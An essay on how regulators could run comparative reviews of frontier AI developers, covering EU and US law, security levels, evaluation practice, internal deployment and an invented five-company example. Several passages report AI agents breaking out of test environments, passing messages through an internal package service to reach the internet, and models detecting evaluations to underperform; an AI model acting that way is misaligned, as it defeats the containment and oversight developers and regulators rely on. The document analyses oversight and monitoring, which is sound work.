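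The questions were close to those a bank examiner might ask. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* lists questions about how companies protect models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do about those evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. A compulsory questionnaire for more than 30 companies is a big step up from the AI Safety Index, which surveyed nine and got five replies. It becomes a horizontal review only if the Commission judges the answers by the same criteria. If the ECB's cyber test is any guide, the questionnaire will change little at the weakest companies unless someone follows up on bad answers.

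The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to show how they meet the Act's requirements, should make the comparison easier. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memo for the safety group Apollo Research, notes that signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. They must also write a report on each model that covers how they have used it, including to develop or evaluate other models, and how they intend to develop it over the next six months. A reviewer could compare these reports. However, companies that comply with the Act in other ways may hand over documents that are hard to compare with the rest.

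The Commission can also evaluate the models under Article 92. It can do this when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The second ground doesn't require suspicion that a company has broken the law, so the Commission could in principle run the same test on several companies' models to investigate a risk they share.

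*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission ask for access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that the company's own employees have. The company may not impose technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation. As written, the regulation allows more access than METR got from any of the four companies in its pilot.

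But these powers are for evaluating a model, while a horizontal review mostly examines what people at the company do. An evaluator with full access to a model could learn that it is good at breaking into networks without learning whether anyone reads the alerts at weekends. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that a July 2026 amendment gave the AI Office the power to conduct on-site inspections. That would help a great deal, but the amendment covers the office's supervision of certain AI systems, meaning products built on models. Inspectors might have trouble using it to examine how a company guards an unreleased model.

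The Commission's power to order corrections also has a gap. Under *Article 93* it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can make a company's commitments legally binding. But it can require a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A bank examiner who finds that alerts go unread can write a finding. The Commission would have to evaluate the model first, persuade the company to offer a commitment, or start a case that could end in a fine. I expect most companies to offer the commitment, because the alternative is worse for them, and a binding commitment works much like a supervisory finding.

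### Two containment failures, two investigations

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, and Anthropic then found similar break-ins in its own records. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the decision could slip to January and that the Commission says it is still assessing the replies.

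When the same thing goes wrong at two companies within months, a bank supervisor would want to know how all the others prevent it. The two investigations will establish whether OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that came forward, broke the law, but not how other developers prevent such incidents. Borak also mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models, but the reports of planned investigations don't name Meta. A company with no known incident may have better containment, or it may never have searched its transcripts.

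The Commission could do both. Constantin reports that the security questions in its wider requests already include whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission could use what it learns from the two investigations to ask every developer better questions, such as who can open a test environment's connection to the internet and how soon someone would notice. If it doesn't, other companies may conclude that disclosure mainly leads to being investigated.

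### Does the Act cover tests?

Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to these two incidents, which happened during tests. The Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

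The answer may depend on which model was running. If the company had never released or used the model, the exclusion seems to fit well. The Commission has a better case if the model was already on the market, because a provider's duty to manage the risks of such a model covers its whole life, including development. Pistillo separates this duty from the question of whether the Act covers models that a company only uses internally.

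The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside another company's servers is operating in those conditions. But nobody meant to run the test there, so this looks like a weak basis for a case.

Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment, but suggests that it arguably applies once a company makes a model available to its own staff, unless the company built and uses the model solely for scientific research. Testing before that point is arguably outside the Act. The Act's explanatory text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, makes it hard to argue that a model used to help build the next model is used only for scientific research. The text treats product-oriented research separately and exempts it only until the model goes into service or on sale. Employees who use a model every day to build a commercial product have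 probably put it into service.

The narrow reading would exclude from a horizontal review much of what the reviewer most needs to see, including tests before release and perhaps internal use. It could also undermine the comparison, because some companies might voluntarily answer the Commission's questions about internal use while others refused on legal grounds.

### What US law provides

California's law, SB 53, avoids part of this dispute because it explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. As passed in 2025, it also requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and to send the office summaries of their assessments of internal use. Starting in 2027, the office is due to publish an anonymized annual report on the incidents.

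So California will receive the same kinds of information from several companies, which is a start, but each company describes its own risks in its own terms. If one summary is two pages long and another is forty, the office would need examiners to find out which company was more careful.

New York's RAISE Act puts an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office is due to start work in 2027, assessing large developers and reporting annually. The department's existing staff know how to set a common scope for reviews and vet the findings, which most AI agencies would have to learn. They know much less about AI, and the law relies mainly on what developers publish and report. If the office can't question developers' staff or test their records, its assessments would be closer to the AI Safety Index than to a bank review.

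Illinois has passed a frontier AI law too. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. State supervisors could therefore more easily check whether companies keep their promises than whether those promises are good enough.

The federal government has less formal authority but has intervened more forcefully. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government early access to their top models. That month the administration also restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which ARI describes as a de facto licensing scheme.

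Delaying a release is a severe sanction, but the government can impose it without comparing companies. A framework for testing models before release also covers little of how a company protects them or uses them internally. ARI criticizes the government for not specifying its criteria. Without criteria, a company whose model is held back can't easily tell what to fix, and its competitors learn only that they should stay on good terms with the administration.

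### A supervisor modeled on the Federal Reserve

ARI's August 2026 plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would cover developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for these developers' safety frameworks. A standing oversight team, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would examine each company's practices, and other teams would test its models.

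ARI needs both model tests and examiners because each can catch what the other misses. Tests can show that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while examiners can discover that the company never ran the test.

*The Frontier Scenario*, ARI's fictional account of a company called Unicorn AI in its first year under the plan, gives the clearest description of cross-firm work. A team of 10 to 12 examiners works at the company permanently, while a separate group of specialists, organized by type of risk, tests the same risk at every developer. The Federal Reserve similarly pairs dedicated teams with specialist groups. If an evaluation that used to take six weeks now took two, the resident examiners would notice, and the specialists would know how long it takes at other developers.

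In the story, the specialists get further than Unicorn's own testers on hacking tasks, and Unicorn has to improve its elicitation. After similar evaluations at other developers, the regulator requires every developer to use a minimum elicitation method, and companies have 60 days to revise their frameworks. Supporters hope good practice will spread this way. Bowman objected to roughly the same process in bank supervision, but ARI's regulator would publish the requirement as a standard.

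| | European Commission's current powers | ARI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Same information from several developers | Yes, backed by fines | Yes, including quarterly filings on automated AI research |
| Inspection | Deep access to models, less certain access to working practices | Standing examination of practices, plus model tests |
| Comparison | Possible, but no article requires it | Specialists test one risk at every developer |
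| Publication | Must protect business secrets | Frameworks, and an aggregate report on automated research |
| Correction | Binding commitments, restrictions and fines | Penalties, and emergency halts that lapse after 72 hours unless the government goes to court |

ARI avoids the mistake of treating the average company as adequate by having the regulator use its own judgment instead of "averaging industry custom". Evidence that a practice is feasible would inform the minimum safety standard but not limit how high it could be set. However, the standard could never be weakened, and the government could raise it in response to a developer demonstrating stronger measures. This risks the ratchet effect unless the regulator ties each increase to evidence about the risk.

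ARI's plan could also supply a second opinion, which bank reviews usually lack. At first, government examiners would do all the work. If a market of competent private verifiers develops, which ARI says may never happen, a verifier would assess each developer alongside the government on each risk. A marked difference between the two assessments would trigger a further review. By comparing the assessments, the regulator could estimate how much its judgments depend on who makes them, though letting the developer choose the verifier, as ARI proposes, would make the comparison harder to interpret.

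Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, where the goal matters enough to outweigh the danger of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could succeed. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The last seems to me the hardest to be sure about, because there is little evidence on which safety practices work.

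### Auditors and industry bodies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) proposes private auditors, who could do some of the same work. But if each company hired its own auditor, someone would still have to set a common scope and collect the answers. A law could give that job to a regulator and leave most of the fieldwork to the auditors.

Another option is an industry-run body like FINRA, which the brokerage industry funds to police US brokers. FINRA can examine and fine its members. A similar body for AI could pay competitive salaries and might update its questions faster than a government agency. But FINRA works because brokers generally have to belong to it and a federal regulator oversees it. An AI version that companies could leave would have the same weakness as METR's pilot.

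ARI rejects a "self-regulating guild". Under its plan, private verifiers would have no say in setting or interpreting the standards, and only the government could impose penalties. With four or five dominant members, an AI industry body would be much easier for its members to control than one with thousands, so ARI's caution seems right.

### Trade secrets and weak points

Companies will object that a horizontal review gathers all their secrets in one place. This objection is strongest for security, because a thief who obtained a file comparing how five developers protect their models would learn which one to attack and how.

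Reviewers can reduce this risk by reading sensitive material at the company and taking away only their conclusions. The Commission's procedure requires outside experts to maintain security protocols, and the Commission has to assess their security before appointing them. But the Commission can also tell a company to stop logging the Commission's access to a model, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. That keeps the company from learning the test questions, but if someone stole the model through the evaluator's account, the company would have fewer records to investigate. An independent party could hold the logs instead.

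A company also needs a fair chance to dispute a comparison, which is hard when the evidence is its rivals' secrets. Bowman raised a version of this complaint about banks. In cases that may lead to a fine, the Commission's rules give the accused company redacted copies of the documents cited against it, and normally let a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts see the full file. These outsiders can't share its contents, and they must report any job they take with the company or a competitor during the case or in the three years after it. The same arrangement could let a company's outside experts argue that a rival's seven weeks of testing covered a different kind of model.

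The Commission's rules on redaction are also stricter than the terms METR has had to accept. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality and supply a short public description of each passage it removes. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the document as not confidential.

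### Competition law

Competition law generally restricts rivals from sharing commercially sensitive information, and agreeing to delay products can be illegal even when the motive is safety. If five developers met to discuss how long each would test its next model, they would risk breaking the law, because they might learn one another's release dates or agree on a shorter testing period that suited them all.

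The risk is much smaller when a public authority asks each company separately and decides what to pass on. The authority could tell a company that its tests are short for a model of that ability, and describe a better method, without disclosing any company's planned release dates. Each company would still make its own decisions. An industry-run body is more exposed to the risk because its members control the process. Governments could give such a body a narrow legal exemption, but they should then watch for the collusion that appeared so easily in the yardstick experiments.

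### An anonymous report on five companies

Removing names does little when there are so few companies. Suppose a supervisor publishes only the average testing time of the five companies in the earlier example, which is four weeks. The company that tests for seven weeks can work out that its rivals average 3.25. If a sixth company joins the next year and the average rises to 4.5, anyone can calculate that the newcomer tests for about seven weeks, provided the others haven't changed:

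6 × 4.5 − 5 × 4 = 7.

Details identify companies even faster than numbers do. A sentence about a developer whose agents broke into Hugging Face needs no name.

A supervisor should therefore assume that readers will identify the companies, and choose what to publish accordingly. It could name companies where the results are safe to reveal, as the Federal Reserve did with capital shortfalls in 2009. It could describe security weaknesses that several companies share after those companies have fixed them. It could also give each company, in confidence, a full comparison of its own practices with the range across the companies reviewed. ARI proposes public aggregate reports on how far developers have automated their research. These would help track the industry as a whole, but with only a handful of companies, even totals will reveal something about individual ones.

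### Too few examiners, and examiners who get too close

Few people can judge whether a frontier model was tested well, and the developers pay most of them more than a government can. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. In ARI's scenario, each of twelve developers would need a resident team of 10 to 12 examiners, or 120 to 144 in total, not counting specialists. The office's 40 safety staff could fill three or four of those teams.

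Horizontal reviews partly solve this problem. One team of eight that spends a month at each of five companies learns the subject once and needs far fewer people than five permanent teams. The Commission can also draw on the 60 independent experts on its *AI Scientific Panel*, including Brundage and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, the group behind the test of model safeguards described earlier.

When the Commission chooses an expert to evaluate a model, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but a strict reading would exclude many of the best-qualified evaluators, because the people who know most about frontier models have usually worked with the companies that build them.

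The opposite worry is capture, in which examiners who spend years inside a company come to see things its way. ARI describes its resident examiners as "guests, not overseers", an attitude that may be courteous but is also an early sign of capture. Its plan would rotate examination teams, restrict moves between examiners and the companies they examine, and send fees for private verifiers through a fund run by the regulator. Rotation and hiring restrictions also make it harder to recruit from a small pool, so a supervisor can't maximize both independence and expertise. Adding cross-firm specialists, as the Federal Reserve does, protects against capture with less harm to recruitment.

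Politicians can capture a supervisor too. An administration could use secret findings to punish a company it dislikes or protect one it favors. Asking every developer the same questions would make this harder to hide, especially if a court or legislature could see the full comparison.

### Developers outside the supervisor's reach

No single government has authority over every frontier developer. The Commission can question US and Chinese companies because they offer models in the EU, and the August requests went to companies on three continents. Its authority is weaker over a model that a company uses only internally. The Act covers a system that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU, and Pistillo thinks the Act may also apply where people in the EU use the system's output. A developer that used its best model only in California could dispute both grounds.

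US authorities are better placed to examine internal deployment, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind's parent company and Meta all have their headquarters in the US. But a US review would probably not cover DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. The companies reviewed could reasonably complain that they bore the cost while competitors didn't, although a review that found a serious weakness in a company's security would also benefit that company.

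Supervisors could divide the work. In 2007, officials from five countries gave eleven financial firms the same questionnaire and compared the answers without creating a new international regulator. The Commission, New York and California could likewise agree on a core set of questions, if their confidentiality rules let them share the answers. But the bank supervisors already had examiners inside the firms they oversaw. In the US, where most of the leading developers are, no public body yet has that kind of standing access.

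## A worked review of security, evaluation practice and internal deployment

A supervisor with the power to question every frontier developer would need questions that mean the same thing at every company, and examiners would need a way to check the answers against what staff did. No public body has yet run a horizontal review of AI developers, so the questions here are one possible design, based on what developers, their industry group and outside researchers have published.

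### Security

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Someone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organization RAND, defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker a company at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
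|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

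The scale gives a supervisor an absolute standard for security, once it has decided which level a model needs.

A company's security level is easier to define than to measure. Suppose the supervisor hires ten experienced attackers for three months. If they get to the weights, the company isn't at level 3, but their failure wouldn't prove that it is, since another ten might have succeeded. Nobody can rehearse an attack by a thousand people over several years. Reviewers should record which levels their tests have ruled out separately from the level the company believes it has reached. They should also revisit RAND's attacker budgets, since attackers with capable AI agents can probably do more with $1 million than they could in 2024.

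| Question | Evidence to request | Check against conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Who can copy the weights of the most capable model, released or not? | A list of every person and program with access, plus access logs | Pick 20 people who recently left or changed jobs, and see when they lost access |
| Would staff notice a theft? | Alert rules and on-call schedules | Copy a decoy file as large as the weights on a Saturday night, and time the response |
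| What have hired attackers managed to do? | Full reports of the last two penetration tests, including their limits | Retry the serious flaws that the company has marked as fixed |
| What went wrong in the past year? | Incident records, including near misses | Search one month of raw logs for incidents missing from the records |

The decoy test gives the fairest comparison, because examiners do the same thing at every company and measure the result in minutes. They can also compare how many former employees still had access. The number of people who can copy the weights is useful too, although a company with several research sites may need more people with that access.

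Penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems, are much harder to compare. One company may give its testers six weeks and an employee's laptop, while another gives them a week and the address of its public website. If the second test finds no flaws, that is only weak evidence of good security. Incident counts can even make a more secure company look worse, since better monitoring finds more incidents. Protection against weight theft matters only for models whose weights the company hasn't released.

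Reviewers can't take a security standard from the industry. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), written after discussions among member companies, acknowledges limited consensus on what counts as a security "best practice". A horizontal review could at least describe what the companies do, and reviewers could use RAND's security levels to help judge whether it is enough.

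RAND's scale is about people trying to steal a model, but the threat at OpenAI in July 2026 came from the company's own model. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the agents wrote files to Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. They used it to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and reached the internet through it. The service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and staff began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

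Reviewers should also ask each company which services its isolated environments still connect to, then run an agent tasked with escaping those environments. OpenAI now runs such escape tests itself, using teams of its strongest models. To compare companies, reviewers would need to use the same agent and time limit at each one, because a weaker model makes the test easier to pass.

Examiners could also ask OpenAI for a list of nominated incidents it chose not to publish. Under its disclosure policy, any employee can nominate an incident for publication, and the company's Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Examiners would learn more from this list than from the published incidents. Other companies may have no such list, which would also be useful to know.

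### Evaluation practice

| Question | Evidence to request | Check against conduct |
|---|---|---|
| How hard did testers try to draw out dangerous abilities? | Hours of skilled work, computing budget, tools and number of attempts | Give the reviewers' own testers the same model and a fixed budget, and see what more they get from it |
| Did they test the model that the company released? | The date and identifier of every version tested or released | Compare digital fingerprints of the tested and released files |
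| Did the company set its thresholds before seeing results? | The threshold document with its full edit history | Compare the last edit with the date of the first results |
| Who can delay a release? | The written rule, and every request for more time in the past year | Read the messages about the latest refusal, and interview the people who asked |

The number of weeks spent testing is the easiest measure of elicitation to collect and probably the worst. Hours of skilled work are a better measure, but a company could still waste them. The most informative check is for the reviewers to try to elicit the model's capabilities themselves. If a company's testers got a model to complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and the reviewers get it to complete 65% in a few days, the company didn't try hard enough.

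The version tested matters because a model keeps changing until release, and often afterwards. A company might test a version from the middle of training, or one trained to refuse dangerous requests. Testing the latter mostly measures refusals, so testers looking for the limits of a model's ability also need a version that doesn't refuse.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Examiners should ask every company for the same analysis, because a company may report no such behavior only because it never looked for it.

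Thresholds are hard to compare even when companies worry about the same danger. The Frontier Model Forum finds that most thresholds for cyberattacks concern either help for unskilled attackers or attacks that need no human. But Amazon's threshold is met if a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, could use the model to find and exploit valuable new flaws. One of Meta's is met if the model can break into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish, so a model could cross Amazon's threshold long before Meta's.

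Other companies use terms such as "significant" or "material" help, which the Forum concedes require developers to use their own judgement and may make comparison harder. An examiner therefore can't assume that a company whose model crossed its threshold has the more dangerous model. She can fairly compare whether each company defined its threshold as a specific score before testing, such as solving six of ten named tasks. Without that definition, a company can interpret "significant" to suit almost any result.

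A company's written policy only partly answers the question about delay. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, executives approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The group can ask for more testing or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. How much power this gives the safety staff depends on how executives respond to a request to delay a launch by two weeks when it is already under way. If a company has no record of refusing such requests, its executives may be cooperative, or its testers may have learned not to ask. Interviews are the best way to find out which explanation is right.

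If a model does have a dangerous ability, reviewers also need to know how well the company's safeguards work. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a paper from the research organization GovAI, recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, separately for each kind of biological risk, along with how often the safeguards block harmless questions. Without that second number, a company could get a perfect score by refusing to discuss biology. It also recommends reporting how easily someone can get past the safeguards and what the model will do afterwards.

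GovAI also recommends reporting results for each major way a company offers a model, because the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms. This would help reviewers avoid mistaking one such difference for carelessness. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) points out that a company that lets anyone download its model may use different protections from one that runs the model on its own servers. Open-weight developers generally can't monitor users or cut them off, so they would lose any point the scoring grid gave for monitoring.

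A fairer measure would be what an attacker with a given amount of skill, time and money could get from the model as the company offers it. The open-weight developer might still come last, but for the harm its model could do rather than for lacking a control it can't use. GovAI sketches "safeguard levels" along these lines, which would grade protection against misuse roughly as RAND's levels grade protection against theft. The sketch is preliminary, partly because current evaluations mostly test the safeguards on the model itself and neglect access controls and monitoring after release.

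### Internal deployment

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes in unusual detail how the company handles a model before the public sees it. OpenAI divides the process into three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model enters each new stage. During research, the model stays in an environment with no internet connection. During internal deployment, employees use it for ordinary work, and it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems.

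日本時事新聞 reports that, before that second stage, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests replay records of real coding work to see what the new model would have done. OpenAI also applies the filters against biological and cyber misuse that it uses for the public. As a rule, employees who use its coding agent must let an automated reviewer check risky actions and send them back to the user.

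Two developers with identical practices could give different answers to the question "Do you review a model before staff use it?" OpenAI would answer yes, although its researchers can already use the model inside the isolated environment, sometimes on a very large scale. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A competitor might count that as internal deployment and answer no. An examiner can avoid this problem by asking for the date when someone outside the training team first used the model, which means much the same thing everywhere.

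| Question | Evidence to request | Check against conduct |
|---|---|---|
| What did the company review before staff used the model? | Dates of each review, first staff use, first internet access and first access to company code | Search the usage logs for anything earlier |
| How much of the AI's work does a person check? | A random sample of recent work, drawn by the examiners | Ask the person who approved a change to explain what it did |
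| How fast can the company stop a model, and who can order it? | Records of past halts and drills, plus the on-call list | Order an unannounced halt of a small job, and time each step |

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for an even earlier check, in which developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (where a model learns from repeated attempts and feedback). If several companies wrote such documents, examiners could compare the arguments as well as the dates. They might find, for instance, that two companies rely on the same monitoring method but only one has tested it.

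An impressive shutdown time can mislead readers about how quickly a developer will stop a model in practice. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that covers every job in which a model generates output on the company's research infrastructure. The system stops the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the system fails. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes, a person began looking three minutes later, and the job stopped about two and a half hours after that.

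Those times don't separate how long staff spent deciding from how long they spent stopping the job. A 35-second switch shortens only the last step. If another company reported ten minutes, measured from the first sign of trouble, its number would look 17 times worse than OpenAI's even though it might stop a runaway agent sooner. Examiners should time the alert, the first human review, the decision and the halt separately. They should also ask whether the switch works on the models that employees use outside the research systems.

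### Why 26% and 88% can't be compared

Two developers recently published figures on how much of their own research AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking this share, the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. It reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

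*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic extracted about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude studied how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how automated they were. The evaluator used a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

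A month later, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind. Google found no significant end-to-end speed-up of its AI research.

Whether Google DeepMind or Anthropic looks more automated depends on what "steer" means. Humans steered or contributed to 88% of the work at Google DeepMind, which leaves 12% for AI, compared with the 26% that Claude led at Anthropic. On those figures, Anthropic looks more automated. But on Anthropic's scale, a person still sets the goal and supervises the tasks that Claude leads, and Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. If setting a goal counts as steering, then humans steered or contributed to all of the work at Anthropic, and Google DeepMind looks more automated.

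The figures also count different things. A code change might be a one-line fix, while a research task might be a week of experiments with little code. The rating was also done by Anthropic's own model. Neither figure measures how much of the AI's work a person checks, which is what a supervisor would most want to know. An engineer can steer an agent closely without reading what it wrote, or read every line after leaving it to work alone.

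A common template would set the same unit, dates, definitions and rater for every company. Examiners could draw 200 code changes and 200 experiments at random from the same two weeks at each company. For each, they would record whether a person chose the task, wrote any of it, read the result before it took effect, and changed anything. With 200 items, the margin of error is at most about seven percentage points, so examiners could distinguish 26% from 12% but not 20% from 15%. They should also take a separate, larger sample of changes to monitoring, security and training code, where a mistake in an unread change could do the most harm.

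Anthropic's oversight figures need similar care. According to 凤凰网, automated systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for a closer look, and about 50 of the highest-priority ones, or one in 2,000, go to a human. That low ratio depends partly on how readily the systems flag transcripts. A company that flagged only 1,000 and had people read 50 would appear 100 times as diligent, when its systems might just flag less readily.

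Examiners most need to know whether the transcripts that no person reads include serious cases, which they could check by reading a random sample. If they read 200 and all were harmless, up to about 1.5% of the rest could still be serious, at the usual 95% confidence. At Anthropic's volume, that would be up to 1,500 transcripts a week. To lower that limit to 100 a week, examiners would have to read about 3,000 and find no serious cases. This is a lot of reading, but it would give them a number they could compare across companies, as long as the definition of "serious" was the same.

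### Five invented companies

The companies, figures and documents in this example are all invented. A supervisor reviews how five developers, called Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm, tested their latest models for dangerous abilities. Their testing times are the same as in the earlier example of five companies.

One team examines all five companies and gives each a copy of the same model, in which the supervisor has hidden 20 harmless abilities that stand in for dangerous ones. Each company's testers look for them using their usual methods. The supervisor has decided in advance that adequate testing should find at least 16. A company could reasonably dispute that threshold, which is a judgement about how much risk a missed ability poses, but it doesn't depend on how well the other companies do.

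| Company | Weeks of testing | Testers | Tester-weeks | Hidden abilities found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2 | 24 | 48 | 13 |
| Birch | 3 | 10 | 30 | 11 |
| Cedar | 4 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Dogwood | 4 | 8 | 32 | 11 |
| Elm | 7 | 8 | 56 | 14 |

The team scores five practices from 0 to 4, where 3 means adequate for the risk. Its first draft of the grid measures effort by weeks of testing, so Alder gets 1 and Cedar gets 3. At the vetting meeting, an examiner who knows Alder well objects that the company put 24 people on testing and finished sooner. The team switches to tester-weeks, which raises Alder's score to 3 and lowers Cedar's to 1.

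The examiners have just changed their scoring rule after seeing the results, which is awkward because they are about to criticize Cedar for moving a threshold in the same way. To justify the change, they write down the reason, apply the new rule to all five companies, and check it against evidence that the rule doesn't use. In the common test, Alder's testers found 13 hidden abilities and Cedar's found 3, so tester-weeks seem to measure effort better than weeks do. Without that test, the examiners would have had little except Alder's own claims to support the change.

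| Company | Effort | Right version tested | Thresholds set first | Power to delay | Hidden abilities | Scores below best peer | Scores below standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Birch | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cedar | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Dogwood | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Elm | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Of the developers reviewed, Cedar is the furthest behind. Its written policy looks much like the others', but its records don't match the policy. Staff tested a version of the model that they then trained for another six weeks. The edit history shows that four days after the first results, someone raised the threshold for cyberattacks to just above the model's score. Two testers asked for another two weeks, and the head of product refused within the hour.

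The earlier calculation of ranking errors showed that a company can finish narrowly last by chance, so a second team examines Cedar and Birch from scratch. Neither company's total changes by more than two points, and Cedar, with 3 points out of 20, remains far behind Birch, with 13. But a two-point change could reorder Alder, Birch and Dogwood, whose totals are within a point of one another, so their order isn't meaningful.

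All five companies share a weakness in testing for hidden abilities. Five of the 20 abilities appear only when the model has been working on one task for more than a day, and no company ran a test that long. Together, the companies found the other 15, so even a company that combined everyone's methods would have fallen one short of the standard.

The last two columns of the grid show how much the choice of benchmark matters. Judging every practice against the best peer would produce 15 criticisms, eight of them about practices that were already adequate, such as Alder's choice of which version to test. Elm would get no criticism, although its testers missed six hidden abilities. Judging against the standard produces 11 criticisms. It removes those eight and adds four, for Alder, Birch, Dogwood and Elm, which all matched the best score on hidden abilities, a score that was itself too low.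 The Federal Reserve's rule against measuring banks by the best of the group would prevent the unnecessary criticism of Alder, but reviewers would still need the written standard to identify Elm's failure.

Each company gets a private letter. Cedar's reads, in part:

> You tested an earlier version of the model than the one you released, and you changed a threshold after seeing the results. Your testing took 12 tester-weeks, while the other four companies took between 30 and 56 for models of similar ability. Within 30 days, test the released version against the original threshold and send us all the results. Within 60 days, give someone outside the product team the power to delay a release.

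The other letters are shorter:

- Birch lets its chief executive overrule the head of safety without giving a reason. From now on, the chief executive has to write one down and send it to the board.
- Dogwood has a threshold for "significant" help with biological weapons, and its testers couldn't agree on what the word meant. It must set a pass mark before its next test.
- Alder learns that its short testing period was not a weakness, and why the examiners first thought it was.
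- Elm learns that it made the greatest effort of the five and still fell short, which might stop it from relaxing.

All five letters contain the same finding about long tasks. Within six months, each company must find at least 16 of a new set of 20 hidden abilities. The supervisor describes the kind of ability they missed but doesn't prescribe a method, because if all five companies used the same one, they could all start missing the same other abilities.

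The public summary reads:

> We reviewed how five developers tested their latest models for dangerous abilities. None found enough of the abilities we had hidden in a test model, partly because none tested it on tasks lasting more than a day. All five must correct this within six months. One developer also fell well short on the four other practices we examined, and must retest a model that is already public. Two others must each correct one further weakness. Testing periods ranged from two to seven weeks, but longer testing was not reliably better.

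The summary doesn't name any companies, which protects Cedar but may be unfair to Alder. If journalists know that Alder tested for only two weeks, many will assume that Alder is the company that has to retest. Where the law allows, the supervisor could name Cedar once the retest is complete, or sooner if Cedar misses the deadline.

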